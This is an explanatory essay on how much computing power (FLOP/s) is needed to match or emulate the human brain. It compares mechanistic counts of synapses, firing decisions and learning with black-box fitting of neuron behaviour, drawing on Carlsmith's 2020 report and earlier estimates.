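# Estimating the computing power needed to emulate a brain: modelling its mechanisms or fitting its recorded behaviour

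## What is being estimated, and the two ways of estimating it

Neuroscientists, computer scientists and AI forecasters have long tried to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to do what a human brain does. Their estimates differ by many factors of ten. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, put the odds at better than even that a computer running at 1e15 FLOP/s could match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. FLOP/s are, roughly, arithmetic operations per second, and 1e15 is a one followed by fifteen zeros. He gave a less than 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required. One calculation he discusses nevertheless gives about 2e21. It starts from an artificial neural network that reproduces the output of a single simulated neuron, and multiplies the FLOP/s needed to run that network by the number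 of neurons in the brain.

The two figures differ by a factor of two million. At the 2020 prices Carlsmith quotes, ten graphics processors costing about $100,000 in total would provide enough computing power for the lower figure. The higher one would take some 5,000 copies of Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warns that the science is very far from settled. He also found that mainstream academic work rarely addresses the question directly, and that many existing estimates are informal.

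A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two floating point numbers. A floating point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with significant digits multiplied by a base raised to a power. FLOP measures the total number of operations, and FLOP/s measures the number per second. Using the unit assumes that enough arithmetic could do the same job as neurons, not that neurons do arithmetic themselves.

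The unit leaves out much that a real machine needs, above all memory and fast data transfer. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its connections, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) identifies memory and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of raw processing power. Carlsmith assumes that these other resources are adequate, so we can't tell from his figures which actual computers would be sufficient.

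"Compute" can also mean several quantities, and confusing them can make an estimate wrong by a factor of a billion. Running compute is the rate at which a finished model must compute while it works. Training compute is the total used to make an AI system, and fitting compute is the total used to adjust a brain model to data. ResNet-152, a program that classifies images, uses about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture, but training it took about 1e19 FLOP. Both 1e15 and 2e21 are rates for running a finished model, so they exclude the computation needed to find out what the model should be.

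### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body (the soma), branching dendrites where most signals come in, and a long axon that carries signals away. The tips of the axon meet the dendrites of other neurons at junctions called synapses. Most estimates of the number of synapses are between 1e14 and 1e15.

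Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of certain ions different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and ions flow in, causing a brief jump in voltage called a spike. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can trigger the release of molecules called neurotransmitters. These drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron, whose voltage then shifts up or down. Modellers often summarise the expected size of this shift in one number, the synaptic weight, and much of what neuroscientists call learning is change in these weights.

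A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. A neuron's firing decision is the mapping from all its synaptic inputs to its output spikes, though the term doesn't imply that the neuron chooses. Most of the arithmetic in the estimates is for processing synaptic events or computing firing decisions.

This textbook picture is incomplete. Neurons also release chemicals that diffuse widely and alter groups of cells, some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours, and non-neuronal cells called glia may contribute to what the brain does. Neurons are also hard to study experimentally. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, said that there was no way to measure reliably how a neuron turns a specific pattern of synaptic inputs into an output. This is a problem for any method of modelling whether a neuron fires.

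### Choosing a target

An estimate of the computing power needed to emulate a brain means little unless it specifies what the computer has to do. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out success criteria ranging from an inventory of the brain's parts to the continuation of one person's identity, and noted that different criteria may require different levels of detail. The three targets that matter most for estimating computing power are performing the brain's tasks, reproducing its internal dynamics, and reproducing one particular brain.

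Performing the tasks is the loosest of them. Carlsmith defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour. It does not matter how the machine produces the outputs or whether it has any experiences while doing so.

A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions shows how much computation this freedom can save. *Modeling Single-Neuron Dynamics and Computations* (Herz, Gollisch and colleagues, 2006) describes the cell as multiplying the visual size of an approaching object by its angular velocity. The cell appears to do this by adding the logarithms of the two quantities on its dendrite and passing the sum through a nearly exponential output curve, since exp(log x + log y) = xy. A program that needed only the product could multiply the two numbers directly. Even at a thousand multiplications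 a second, this would take 1,000 FLOP/s, compared with about a million for a standard biophysical model of a single neuron.

That shortcut is unavailable if the target is the brain's internal dynamics. Sandberg and Bostrom call a model that reproduces these dynamics an "emulation", and they formally distinguish it from a simulation. Suppose a system's state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, given a closely similar starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its internal rule is also f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A brain emulation is therefore a computer model meant to reproduce the brain's components and their causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail.

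Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simple models of this kind, with at most five segments per neuron, need 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron for a mouse, or about 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole animal. That is a tenth of Carlsmith's figure for human task performance, although a mouse has roughly a thousandth as many neurons as a human. If each human neuron needed the same computing power, 100 billion of them would need 3e16 to 4e17 FLOP/s. The estimate depends heavily on the chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's own rough figures run from 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of averaged populations of neurons to 1e43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

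The most demanding target is one particular brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion is that the emulation's activity should resemble the original's more than any other brain's, and that the emulation should keep most of the original's memories and skills. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would draw on the stored memory itself, or report that there was none.

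The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave figures for both ends of this range in 2005. He estimated 1e14 to 1e15 calculations per second by scaling up from models that did the work of particular brain regions. For a simulation faithful to an individual personality, he allowed up to 1e19, because he assumed a thousand calculations for every synaptic event to capture interactions within the dendrites. At a fixed level of detail, a model needs about the same computing power whichever brain supplied its parameters. Copying an individual mainly requires far more data. It requires more computing power only if what makes the person distinctive depends on finer detail than what makes a brain work at all. Kurzweil's upper figure allows for that possibility but doesn't show that it is true.

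### What is enough and what is necessary

The brain is a single working example, which limits what it can establish. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge across a river when the only known bridge over it is an old one. If the old bridge is also brick, the builder can count its bricks. Suppose there are 100,000. Then 100,000 bricks are enough, but the count doesn't show the minimum, because a better design might need half as many.

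Estimating the FLOP/s needed to match the brain is like estimating the bricks needed to replace a steel bridge. The builder first has to work out how many bricks would do the work of a given amount of steel. Asking how many FLOP/s are "equivalent" to the brain is worse still, because the question has no answer until someone explains what the comparison is for. Carlsmith separates four possible meanings: the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, the FLOP/s needed to do them in a brain-like way, the FLOP/s needed to do them with a system that a realistic training process or engineering effort could find, and some looser analogy with human-built computers. He thinks each has problems, and asks the more modest question of whether a given budget is big enough, supposing that someone has the right software.

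The estimates of 1e15 and 2e21 FLOP/s do not contradict each other. If a collection of networks running at 2e21 FLOP/s did everything that the brain's neurons do, it would prove that 2e21 is enough, but a more efficient program might need only a millionth of that. Proving that a large number is necessary would require ruling out every method that uses less computation, and nobody knows how to do that for the brain's tasks in general. Carlsmith acknowledges that it is easier to show that a given amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary, and this asymmetry runs through his whole report.

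The brain may still give some indication of the minimum computing power needed. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Carlsmith's project, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, those tasks could not be done with much less computing power than the brain uses. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, and it would need support from outside neuroscience, since measurements of the brain cannot show how well a different design would do.

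### The two approaches and the five classes of neuron model

One way to estimate the computing power needed to emulate a brain is to add up the computing power needed to model each of its parts. The other is to treat a piece of the brain as a box with inputs and outputs and find a program that behaves like the box. Herz and colleagues sort models of single neurons into five classes by how much biology they contain, and the two approaches fall towards opposite ends of that scale.

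Detailed compartmental models include the most biological detail. Modellers start from an anatomical reconstruction of a cell and divide its dendritic tree into segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. A complicated tree can need more than 1,000 segments. A computer then steps the equations for all the segments forward in time. Simulations of Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, predicted that a net inhibitory current underlies some of their spike patterns, and experiments later supported this prediction.

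Reduced compartmental models keep only a few segments, often one for the dendrites and one for the soma. Three segments are enough to explain how certain neurons in the auditory brainstem compare the arrival times of a sound at the two ears.

Single-compartment models discard the cell's shape altogether. The classic is the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which treats the membrane as a capacitor that several currents charge and discharge:

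C · dV/dt = I − gNa(V − ENa) − gK(V − EK) − gL(V − EL)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C its capacitance and I the input current. Each g is the conductance of one kind of channel (sodium, potassium or a general leak), and each E is the voltage at which the current through that channel reverses. The sodium and potassium conductances change with V, which is how the equations produce a spike. Carlsmith takes his compute figures from Izhikevich's 2004 comparison. The Hodgkin-Huxley model needs about 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s. An integrate-and-fire model, which sums its inputs and emits a spike at a threshold, needs 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts both in this class, so choosing the class still leaves the compute requirement uncertain by a factor of about a hundred or more. A detailed model with a thousand Hodgkin-Huxley segments would need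 over a billion FLOP/s per neuron, not counting the coupling between segments.

Cascade models leave out the ions as well. The simplest pass the input through a linear filter, which weights its recent history, and then through a curve that converts the result into a firing rate. The locust's logarithms fit this pattern, and Carlsmith regards the artificial neurons of deep learning as variants of it. The last kind, black-box models, contains no biology. These models give the probability p(R|S) of each response R to each stimulus S, which the experimenter can estimate directly from the recordings.

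A mechanistic estimate adds up the operations needed to model the brain's biological processes. The estimator lists the processes that carry signals, estimates the FLOP needed to model each one once, multiplies by how many times it happens per second, and sums the results. Carlsmith's rule for choosing which processes to list is that a process inside a cell matters only if it affects the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right may ignore the rest of the cell.

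For a black-box estimate, researchers skip the list and take the inputs and outputs of some neural tissue, fit a flexible model (now usually an artificial neural network) until it predicts the outputs, and count the operations that the fitted model uses. Biology enters only through the data. The network is not quite a black-box model in the strict sense of Herz and colleagues, because it has layers and connections whose operations can be counted, whereas a bare table of probabilities has no obvious operation count. But the researchers chose those layers, and a different choice might have fitted the data as well with fewer operations.

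A third kind of estimate, function matching, is easy to confuse with the black-box estimate. It uses the computing power needed by an artificial system that does the same work as a brain region, whether or not the system predicts any neuron's activity. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. For example, the roboticist Hans Moravec judged in 1988 that a computer could do the retina's job with 1e9 calculations per second, and scaled this up to 1e14 for the whole brain.

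In practice the classes overlap. A detailed compartmental model is a tree of Hodgkin-Huxley units, and mathematicians can reduce a Hodgkin-Huxley model to a cascade. A two-layer cascade can replace the dendritic tree of a pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex, as long as the statistics of the input stay constant, but Herz and colleagues report that it fails when they change over time. Signals in a cascade run only forwards, while neighbouring segments of a real dendrite influence each other in both directions, which allows sustained activity, oscillation and chaos. Whether the cascade is good enough therefore depends on the input the cell receives in a living brain, which is poorly known for most cells.

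The approaches also overlap. Biophysical models have free parameters that modellers must set from recordings, often pooling measurements from different cells, and errors in setting them carry over into a mechanistic estimate. Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap, complained in an interview with MIRI, an AI safety research institute, that the roadmap had concentrated on collecting structural data and had not explicitly addressed how to identify an unknown "black box" system, a problem he considered fundamental. Carlsmith discusses the 2e21 figure under the mechanistic method because the network behind it stands in for one component of a mechanistic model, the firing decision. Knowing whether an estimate's size reflects a judgement about biology or the size of a network that happened to fit is more important than how the estimate is classified.

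Adding biological detail does not necessarily make a model more accurate. Brette (2015), in *What Is the Most Realistic Single-Compartment Model of Spike Initiation?*, distinguishes between the kinds of predictions a model can make and whether those predictions are correct. A Hodgkin-Huxley model can make predictions about sodium currents, which an integrate-and-fire model does not represent, but it may still be worse at predicting when the cell will spike.

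### Matching recordings and matching tasks

Both approaches usually check their models against recordings, but a model could match recordings well without doing what the brain does. Carlsmith compares this to someone who can predict a good deal about a conversation from statistics on common sounds, changes in volume and turn-taking, but can't produce one meaningful sentence. A neuron model that predicts most of a cell's spikes might similarly fail to capture what matters about them. Stephen Baccus, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that correlation scores don't reflect what a signal means, and gave the example of a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes.

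Conversely, a model could get many biological details wrong and still do a circuit's job. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and lobsters produce the rhythms that drive its muscles, and simulations with very different synaptic strengths and cell properties produce nearly the same rhythm. (Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, cautions that its biology also ensures smooth transitions between different modes of operation, which most computational models fail to capture.) Researchers know roughly what this circuit has to do, but they don't know that for most circuits in the human brain, so they test models against recordings, the data they have. They haven't settled how close the match must be, and a stricter standard may well require a larger model and so produce a larger estimate.

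### Why forecasters wanted the number

Moravec and Kurzweil wanted an estimate of the brain's computing power so they could date the arrival of human-level AI. They extended the historical trend in computer hardware to find the year in which an affordable machine would match the brain. Both knew the standard objection that hardware does nothing without the right software. Moravec argued that computer power set the pace of AI, and Kurzweil gave a chapter of his 2005 book to the software. Carlsmith wrote his report for a different use, a forecast that his colleague Ajeya Cotra was working on. Her forecast, now known as biological anchors, uses the brain's running compute as one input in estimating the compute needed to train a comparable system. Developers use training to obtain software they don't know how to write, so this kind of forecast includes at least a rough estimate of the compute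 needed to produce the software, which the older comparisons left out.

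## Counting operations from the brain's mechanisms

To make a mechanistic estimate, Carlsmith sorts the brain's signalling processes into three groups and adds up the computing power needed to model each:

total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

Standard neuron signalling is the passage of spikes across synapses and the firing decisions that follow. Learning covers the changes that experience makes to both. Other signalling covers all the other ways that cells influence each other, including diffusing chemicals and direct electrical contacts. He concludes that standard signalling and learning need between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s, and that other signalling probably adds too little to change that range. The arithmetic is simple multiplication, so a reader who doubts one of his inputs can replace it and recalculate the estimate.

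### Synaptic events

The compute needed to model the brain's synapses is the number of synapses, times the number of spikes arriving at each one per second, times the FLOP needed to model one arrival.

Even the number of synapses is uncertain, because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Carlsmith uses the usual range of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

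The firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire several hundred times a second, but recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10 times a second. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1, mostly because of an argument about energy that the neuroscientist Peter Lennie published in 2003. Each spike lets sodium and potassium ions cross the membrane, and the cell must pump them back using ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. The energy available to the cortex therefore limits how often its neurons can fire on average.

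AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) retraces Lennie's estimate of how often cortical neurons fire. Brain scans show how fast the human cortex consumes glucose, and each molecule of glucose yields about 30 of ATP, which comes to nearly 6e19 molecules of ATP a second. Lennie attributed about 13% of this to spiking. Divided among 19 billion cortical neurons, that gives each roughly 4e8 molecules a second, and a single spike uses 2.2e9. The average cortical neuron therefore has enough energy for about one spike every six seconds, or 0.16 a second by Lennie's figures. When he chose values that all tended to understate the energy used by a spike, he still got only 0.94 spikes a second. An average of 1.8 a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the entire body does.

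Direct recordings often give much higher rates, but the sample of neurons is biased. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* uses a baseline of about 25 spikes a second for pyramidal neurons in the primary auditory cortex, but cautions that such recordings probably come mainly from large, fast-firing cells. Recordings can easily miss cells that rarely fire, which by one estimate may make up more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex.

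The energy argument covers only the cortex, which has about a fifth of the brain's neurons, but Carlsmith applies the result to all of them. He thinks an average of 10 spikes a second is possible, though Lennie's estimate would then be too low by a factor of 10 to 100. Modellers of cortical circuits do use rates this high. *Targeting operational regimes of interest in recurrent neural networks*, for example, treats 0 to 10 spikes a second as consistent with population averages in living animals. At 10 spikes a second, the brain would have 1e15 to 1e16 synaptic events per second instead of 1e13 to 1e15, and the top of the final range would rise from 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s.

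At its simplest, simulating the arrival of a spike at a synapse takes one addition, in which the program adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Artificial neural networks also multiply each weight by the sending unit's activity, but a spike is either present or absent, so no multiplication is needed. The addition doesn't have to be very precise either. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, whereas published estimates of the number of distinguishable strengths a synapse can have range from two to at least 26. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough.

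In real synapses, a spike releases neurotransmitter only with some probability, which varies between synapses from below 10% to above 90%. Christiano thought a program could imitate this randomness with little computation by drawing random numbers from a simple distribution. Many neural network models leave it out. De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

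The timing of spikes can also matter, because the channels that a neurotransmitter opens take time to close, so one spike's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds and may overlap with another's. In 2010 Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who builds circuits modelled on biology, described this response as a second-order filter lasting 20 milliseconds and estimated that it takes 40 FLOP per event. Adding one FLOP for the weight and ten for learning gave him a minimum of about 50 FLOP per event. He assumed 240 trillion synapses and 5 spikes a second, so his lower bound for the whole brain was 6e16 FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, by contrast, told Carlsmith that models could leave these details out.

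Carlsmith therefore allows between 1 and 100 FLOP per event. The upper figure is somewhat more than Sarpeshkar's filter needs, but Carlsmith did not derive it from a measurement or model. The synaptic budget then ranges from 1e14 × 0.1 × 1 = 1e13 FLOP/s to 1e15 × 1 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s.

### Events and time steps

This budget counts no operations for a synapse while no spike is arriving, an assumption that can matter more than any of its three inputs. Many simulations instead advance in steps of a fixed length and update everything at each step. With steps of one millisecond, a synapse gets a thousand updates a second whether or not it receives a spike. For 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, this means 1e17 to 1e18 updates a second. Even at one FLOP per update, the total equals or exceeds the top of Carlsmith's range. A synapse that receives between one spike a second and one every ten seconds gets 1,000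 to 10,000 updates for each spike, and nearly all of them have no spike to process.

Counting a synapse's operations per spike is reasonable as long as nothing needs computing between spikes. This is true if the synapse's weight is fixed. It can also be true if an effect fades along a known curve, since a program can calculate how far it has faded when the next spike arrives. In 2009, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM updated the neurons in their simulated cortex at every time step but the synapses only when a spike reached them. But if a synapse contains several quantities that keep interacting in ways that a program can't calculate in a single jump, the program must follow them step by step, and the count grows by a factor of a thousand or more. Several experts, including Sandberg and Bostrom in their emulation roadmap, routinely count operations per time step.

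### Firing decisions

Firing decisions can require roughly as many updates as synapses, even though there are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron. Most neuron models run on time steps and update the cell's voltage a thousand times a second or more, while each synapse in the estimate needs updating at most once a second. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, thought, however, that firing decisions would be "in the noise" compared with synapses.

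Carlsmith takes three neuron models as reference points, two of them with operation counts from Izhikevich's 2004 comparison. The simplest is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), common in deep learning, which outputs its summed input if this is above zero and otherwise outputs zero. At one FLOP every 10 milliseconds, a ReLU needs 100 FLOP/s, so 1e11 of them, one per neuron, need 1e13 FLOP/s. Izhikevich's own model has two equations with one squared term between them. It needs 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. A single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model needs 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain.

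The middle figure is his default. Izhikevich reported that a basic integrate-and-fire neuron can't reproduce some ordinary behaviour of real cells, such as firing more and more slowly under a steady input, but that his own model can, with a similar amount of computation. He also argued that his equations differ from a class of Hodgkin-Huxley-type models only by a change of coordinates. Dong Song, who models spike trains in the hippocampus, thinks the effects of the various ion channels overlap so much that fewer equations should be able to produce the same behaviour. If they are right, 1e17 FLOP/s is more than firing decisions require. Carlsmith suspects that most computational neuroscientists with an opinion would agree. But Stephen Larson's experience working on OpenWorm, a project to simulate a nematode worm, has made him think very simple models are unlikely to be adequate.

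The operation counts may be unreliable because they come from the inventor of one of the models, Carlsmith did not check them, and the Hodgkin-Huxley figure assumes a computer can evaluate an exponential in only ten operations.

The length of the time step is just as important. Hansel and colleagues found in 1998 that, with standard methods for solving the equations, large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise correctly only if the steps are very short. With steps of a thousandth of a millisecond, even the integrate-and-fire model would take more operations than the 1e17 allowed for Hodgkin-Huxley. But the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith typically uses one-millisecond steps, and his spiking networks can recognise written digits.

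Computing a firing decision at every step may also be wasteful. Christiano suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over a period and then computing all of its output spikes at once. Sarpeshkar counted 1,200 FLOP for each spike, enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond, and none between spikes. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, this reduces the Hodgkin-Huxley total from 1e17 FLOP/s, near the top of the range, to between 1e13 and 1e14, near the bottom.

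### Dendrites and the tree-structure argument

All three models treat the neuron as a point, but real dendrites do more than carry signals to the cell body. They contain channels that open at particular voltages, and a patch of dendrite can produce its own spike. Researchers who took measurements in living animals found dendritic spikes 5 to 10 times as frequent as spikes in the cell body. They suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of the energy that neural tissue uses. If so, these spikes probably do something useful.

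Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the project, argued that modelling all this activity might still take little computation. Much of what dendrites do is adding up the inputs on one branch and passing the sum through a non-linearity, a function (such as a threshold) whose output isn't proportional to its input. Because a dendrite is a tree, each input enters on one branch and the branches only merge on the way to the cell body. A tree can't have more of these merging points than inputs, so the number of inputs also limits the number of non-linearities.

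Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. If an addition takes 1 FLOP and a non-linearity takes 10, a point neuron, which adds up all its inputs and applies one non-linearity, needs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten dendritic sub-units of 100 each, every sub-unit needs 100 additions and a non-linearity, which makes 10 × 110 = 1,100 FLOP. The cell body then adds up the ten results and applies a final non-linearity, which takes another 20 FLOP and brings the total to 1,120. This is only 11% more than the point neuron needs, although the model with sub-units can compute things that the point neuron can't.

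Each further sub-unit adds 11 FLOP: ten for its non-linearity and one for adding its result at the cell body. In the extreme case of one sub-unit for every input, the whole neuron needs about 11 times as many FLOP as the point neuron. These counts depend on the tree shape. If every sub-unit received all 1,000 inputs, as units in many artificial networks do, the number of additions alone would rise tenfold in the first example and a thousandfold in the extreme case.

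The point neuron in this example, however, uses 1,000 FLOP on its inputs each time it runs, because it processes every synapse at every step. The synaptic budget counts only spikes. With 1,000 inputs firing once a second on average, only one spike arrives in a typical millisecond, and processing it takes one FLOP. If the program also has to evaluate 100 dendritic non-linearities in that millisecond, they take 100 times as much computation as the spike, even at one FLOP each, and 1,000 of them would take 1,000 times as much. Amodei's limit is a multiple of the computation a neuron needs when every input is processed at every step, so it does little to limit how much dendrites could add to a budget that counts only spikes.

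How much sub-units raise the estimate depends on how many each neuron needs. A hundred per neuron, at one FLOP each per millisecond, come to 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, which is within Carlsmith's range. A thousand per neuron, at ten FLOP each, come to 1e18, which is above it. Many published models use far fewer sub-units. Baccus recalled estimates of around five per cell. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues tried to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron. A single-layer network explained 82% of the variation, and one with an added layer of dendritic sub-units explained 94%.

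Those tests used a simulated cell, which may leave out something important. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was not persuaded by arguments based on how little computing such small networks need. Eric Jonas, who has studied the methods of neuroscience critically, thought that active dendrites could conceivably raise the requirement to between 10 and 100,000 times that of a simple model that adds up its inputs. The network behind the estimate of 2e21 FLOP/s is the main evidence for an increase of that size. Carlsmith calls dendritic computation probably the largest uncertainty in how much computing firing decisions require, but leaves the range for them at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

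### Learning

So far the budget describes a brain that never changes. But synapses change in strength, and these changes can last a few hundred milliseconds or much longer. Neurons also alter their electrical properties, and synapses grow and disappear. Someone who can already tie their shoes may not need any of these changes for the few seconds it takes, but learning a new skill depends on them, so a budget meant to cover every task has to include them.

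Some of these changes are so rare that they add little to the estimate. Over two weeks, adult mice eliminated and formed 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit. If 5% of 1e15 human synapses turned over in the same time, the brain would replace about 40 million a second. Even at a million FLOP per replacement, simulating this would take only 4e13 FLOP/s.

The argument from rarity is weaker for changes in synaptic strength. A synapse may change strength only occasionally, but the chemical processes that determine whether it changes could need constant tracking. Some forms of learning depend on whether one neuron fired a few milliseconds before or after another, and a program that updates only when the strength changes would miss that timing.

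Nobody knows what learning rule the brain uses, so Carlsmith considers how much computation several candidates would need. The classic ones are Hebbian rules, under which a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the activity of the neurons on either side of it, and sometimes also on a reward signal. These rules need perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update.

Most of deep learning uses gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The program does this calculation by working backwards through the network, which takes about as much computation as running it forwards, so learning roughly doubles the total. Pearlmutter, Konrad Kording and Blake Richards all favoured estimates of about this size, though researchers dispute whether the brain does anything like gradient descent.

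In 2016, Benna and Fusi proposed a more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several linked variables that change at different speeds. They wanted synapses to change easily enough for the network to learn, without new memories overwriting old ones. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that this model needs 2 to 30 times as much computation as a network with one number per synapse. When Kaplanis and colleagues gave artificial learning systems 30 extra variables per synapse, the systems took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

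Other learning rules would need far more computation. Second-order methods also use the curvature of the error, and their computation per step grows polynomially with the number of neurons and synapses. Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses such a method, and Adam Marblestone, another adviser with a background in neuroscience, had never seen a proposal for how it could.

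On this evidence, Carlsmith assigns learning at most 100 FLOP per synaptic event, and possibly less than one. This gives the same range as before, from below 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. He adds a weak argument from energy use. Maintaining the neurons' resting voltages, firing spikes and restoring the ions afterwards use more than half of the cortex's energy. If computation scales with energy use, adding learning can't do much more than double the computation needed for everything else. However, a process that uses very little energy can still take a lot of computation to simulate.

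The dissenting experts mostly object to treating the synapse as the place where learning happens. Kording suggested that the brain might also adjust individual ion channels, which far outnumber synapses. Jonas had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can store internally. Neither has shown that the brain needs the larger amount of computation, and Carlsmith doesn't treat ignorance about learning as evidence that it does. But his own estimate depends on a short list of known algorithms, and he points out that the brain learns in ways that artificial systems can't yet match.

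### Chemicals, glia and gap junctions

Carlsmith accepts that other kinds of signalling matter to what the brain does, and asks whether modelling them would take as much computing power as modelling spikes and synapses. He expects a process to need less computing power if it is slow, affects large groups of cells at once, or happens rarely.

Neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter whole groups of cells, fit this description best, since many spread by diffusion and take effect slowly. Some neurons also release neuropeptides, which are larger signalling molecules, and may have to fire about 400 times to release a single packet of them. Zador argued for a small budget on the grounds that a signal sent to many cells at once takes fewer bits to specify than separate messages to each. Marder was more cautious, noting that neuroscientists separate fast and slow processes partly because of the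 limits of their experiments and computers, whereas the two interact in the animal. If a program had to update the slow variables as often as the fast ones, their slowness would not reduce the computation needed.

Glia are harder to dismiss, because some act locally and fairly fast. Astrocytes, the glia that wrap around synapses, can detect a single synaptic event, and some respond within about 120 milliseconds. In zebrafish, astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's actions are failing and then trigger a change in behaviour.

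Carlsmith uses the number of glia and their energy use to judge how much computation they would add. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, and only 20% to 40% of glia are astrocytes. So if modelling an astrocyte took as much computation as modelling a neuron, including every astrocyte would less than double the total. A non-neuronal cell also uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. The assumption of equal computation per cell is the weak point, because by one estimate a single human astrocyte supports and modulates roughly two million synapses, hundreds of times as many as a typical neuron has.

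Gap junctions are channels that let current flow quickly and precisely between two neurons, in a fraction of a millisecond. They also pass on small voltage changes continuously, without waiting for a spike. Eliasmith said that a modeller could treat a gap junction as a connection that updates at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, it would need about a thousand times as many updates as an ordinary synapse that receives one spike a second. Gap junctions would therefore have to be more than about a thousand times rarer than such synapses to need fewer updates in total.

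Textbooks describe gap junctions as much rarer than chemical synapses, but Carlsmith has no count showing whether they are rare enough to ignore. Pearlmutter expected them to be easy to model because they behave roughly linearly and without delays. Larson thought they could contribute to nearly chaotic activity, which would take a lot of computation to reproduce. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as secondary, though he admits this could reflect old assumptions or the limits of available instruments.

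### Where the count goes wrong

Carlsmith puts the upper limits for synaptic transmission, firing decisions and learning at about 1e17 FLOP/s each. They add up to 3e17, but he rounds the total to 1e17 because he thinks the inputs are too rough to justify the difference. The three ranges match because he started from one FLOP per synaptic event, added a margin of 10 to 100 times, and observed that this would also cover various models of learning and firing, so the match doesn't independently confirm the estimates. He says his low and high values are neither principled nor fully independent. The budgets for synapses and learning also both depend on the number of synaptic events per second, so an error in the firing rate changes both.

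Earlier estimates have the same weakness. Between 1989 and 2017, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the engineer Carver Mead, Bostrom, Kurzweil and the physicist Max Tegmark all multiplied a number of synapses by a firing rate and counted some unit of computation for each event. Their totals fall within a factor of about a hundred, but they aren't five independent pieces of evidence, because an error in the method would affect all of them. The units also differed, with some estimates in "operations" or bits and others in FLOP.

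| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Total per second | Total at 1 spike per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle (1989) | 1e15 | 10 | 1e16 operations | 1e15 |
| Mead (1990) | 1e16 | 10 | 1e16 operations | 1e16 |
| Bostrom (1998) | 5e14 | 100 | 1e17 operations | 2.5e15 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 1e14 | 200 | 2e16 calculations | 1e14 |
| Tegmark (2017) | 1e15 | 1 | 1e15 FLOP | 1e15 |

(Mead's inputs actually multiply to 1e17, and Carlsmith suspects a mistake. Bostrom counted 5 bits per signal and rounded down from 2.5e17.)

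Most of these firing rates are too high. In 2005 Kurzweil derived his rate of 200 spikes a second from the five milliseconds a neuron takes to recover before it can fire again. That is a neuron's maximum rate, but he used it as though every neuron fired that fast all the time. Lennie's energy calculation rules this out for the cortex. At one spike a second, Kurzweil's 1999 total falls from 2e16 to 1e14.

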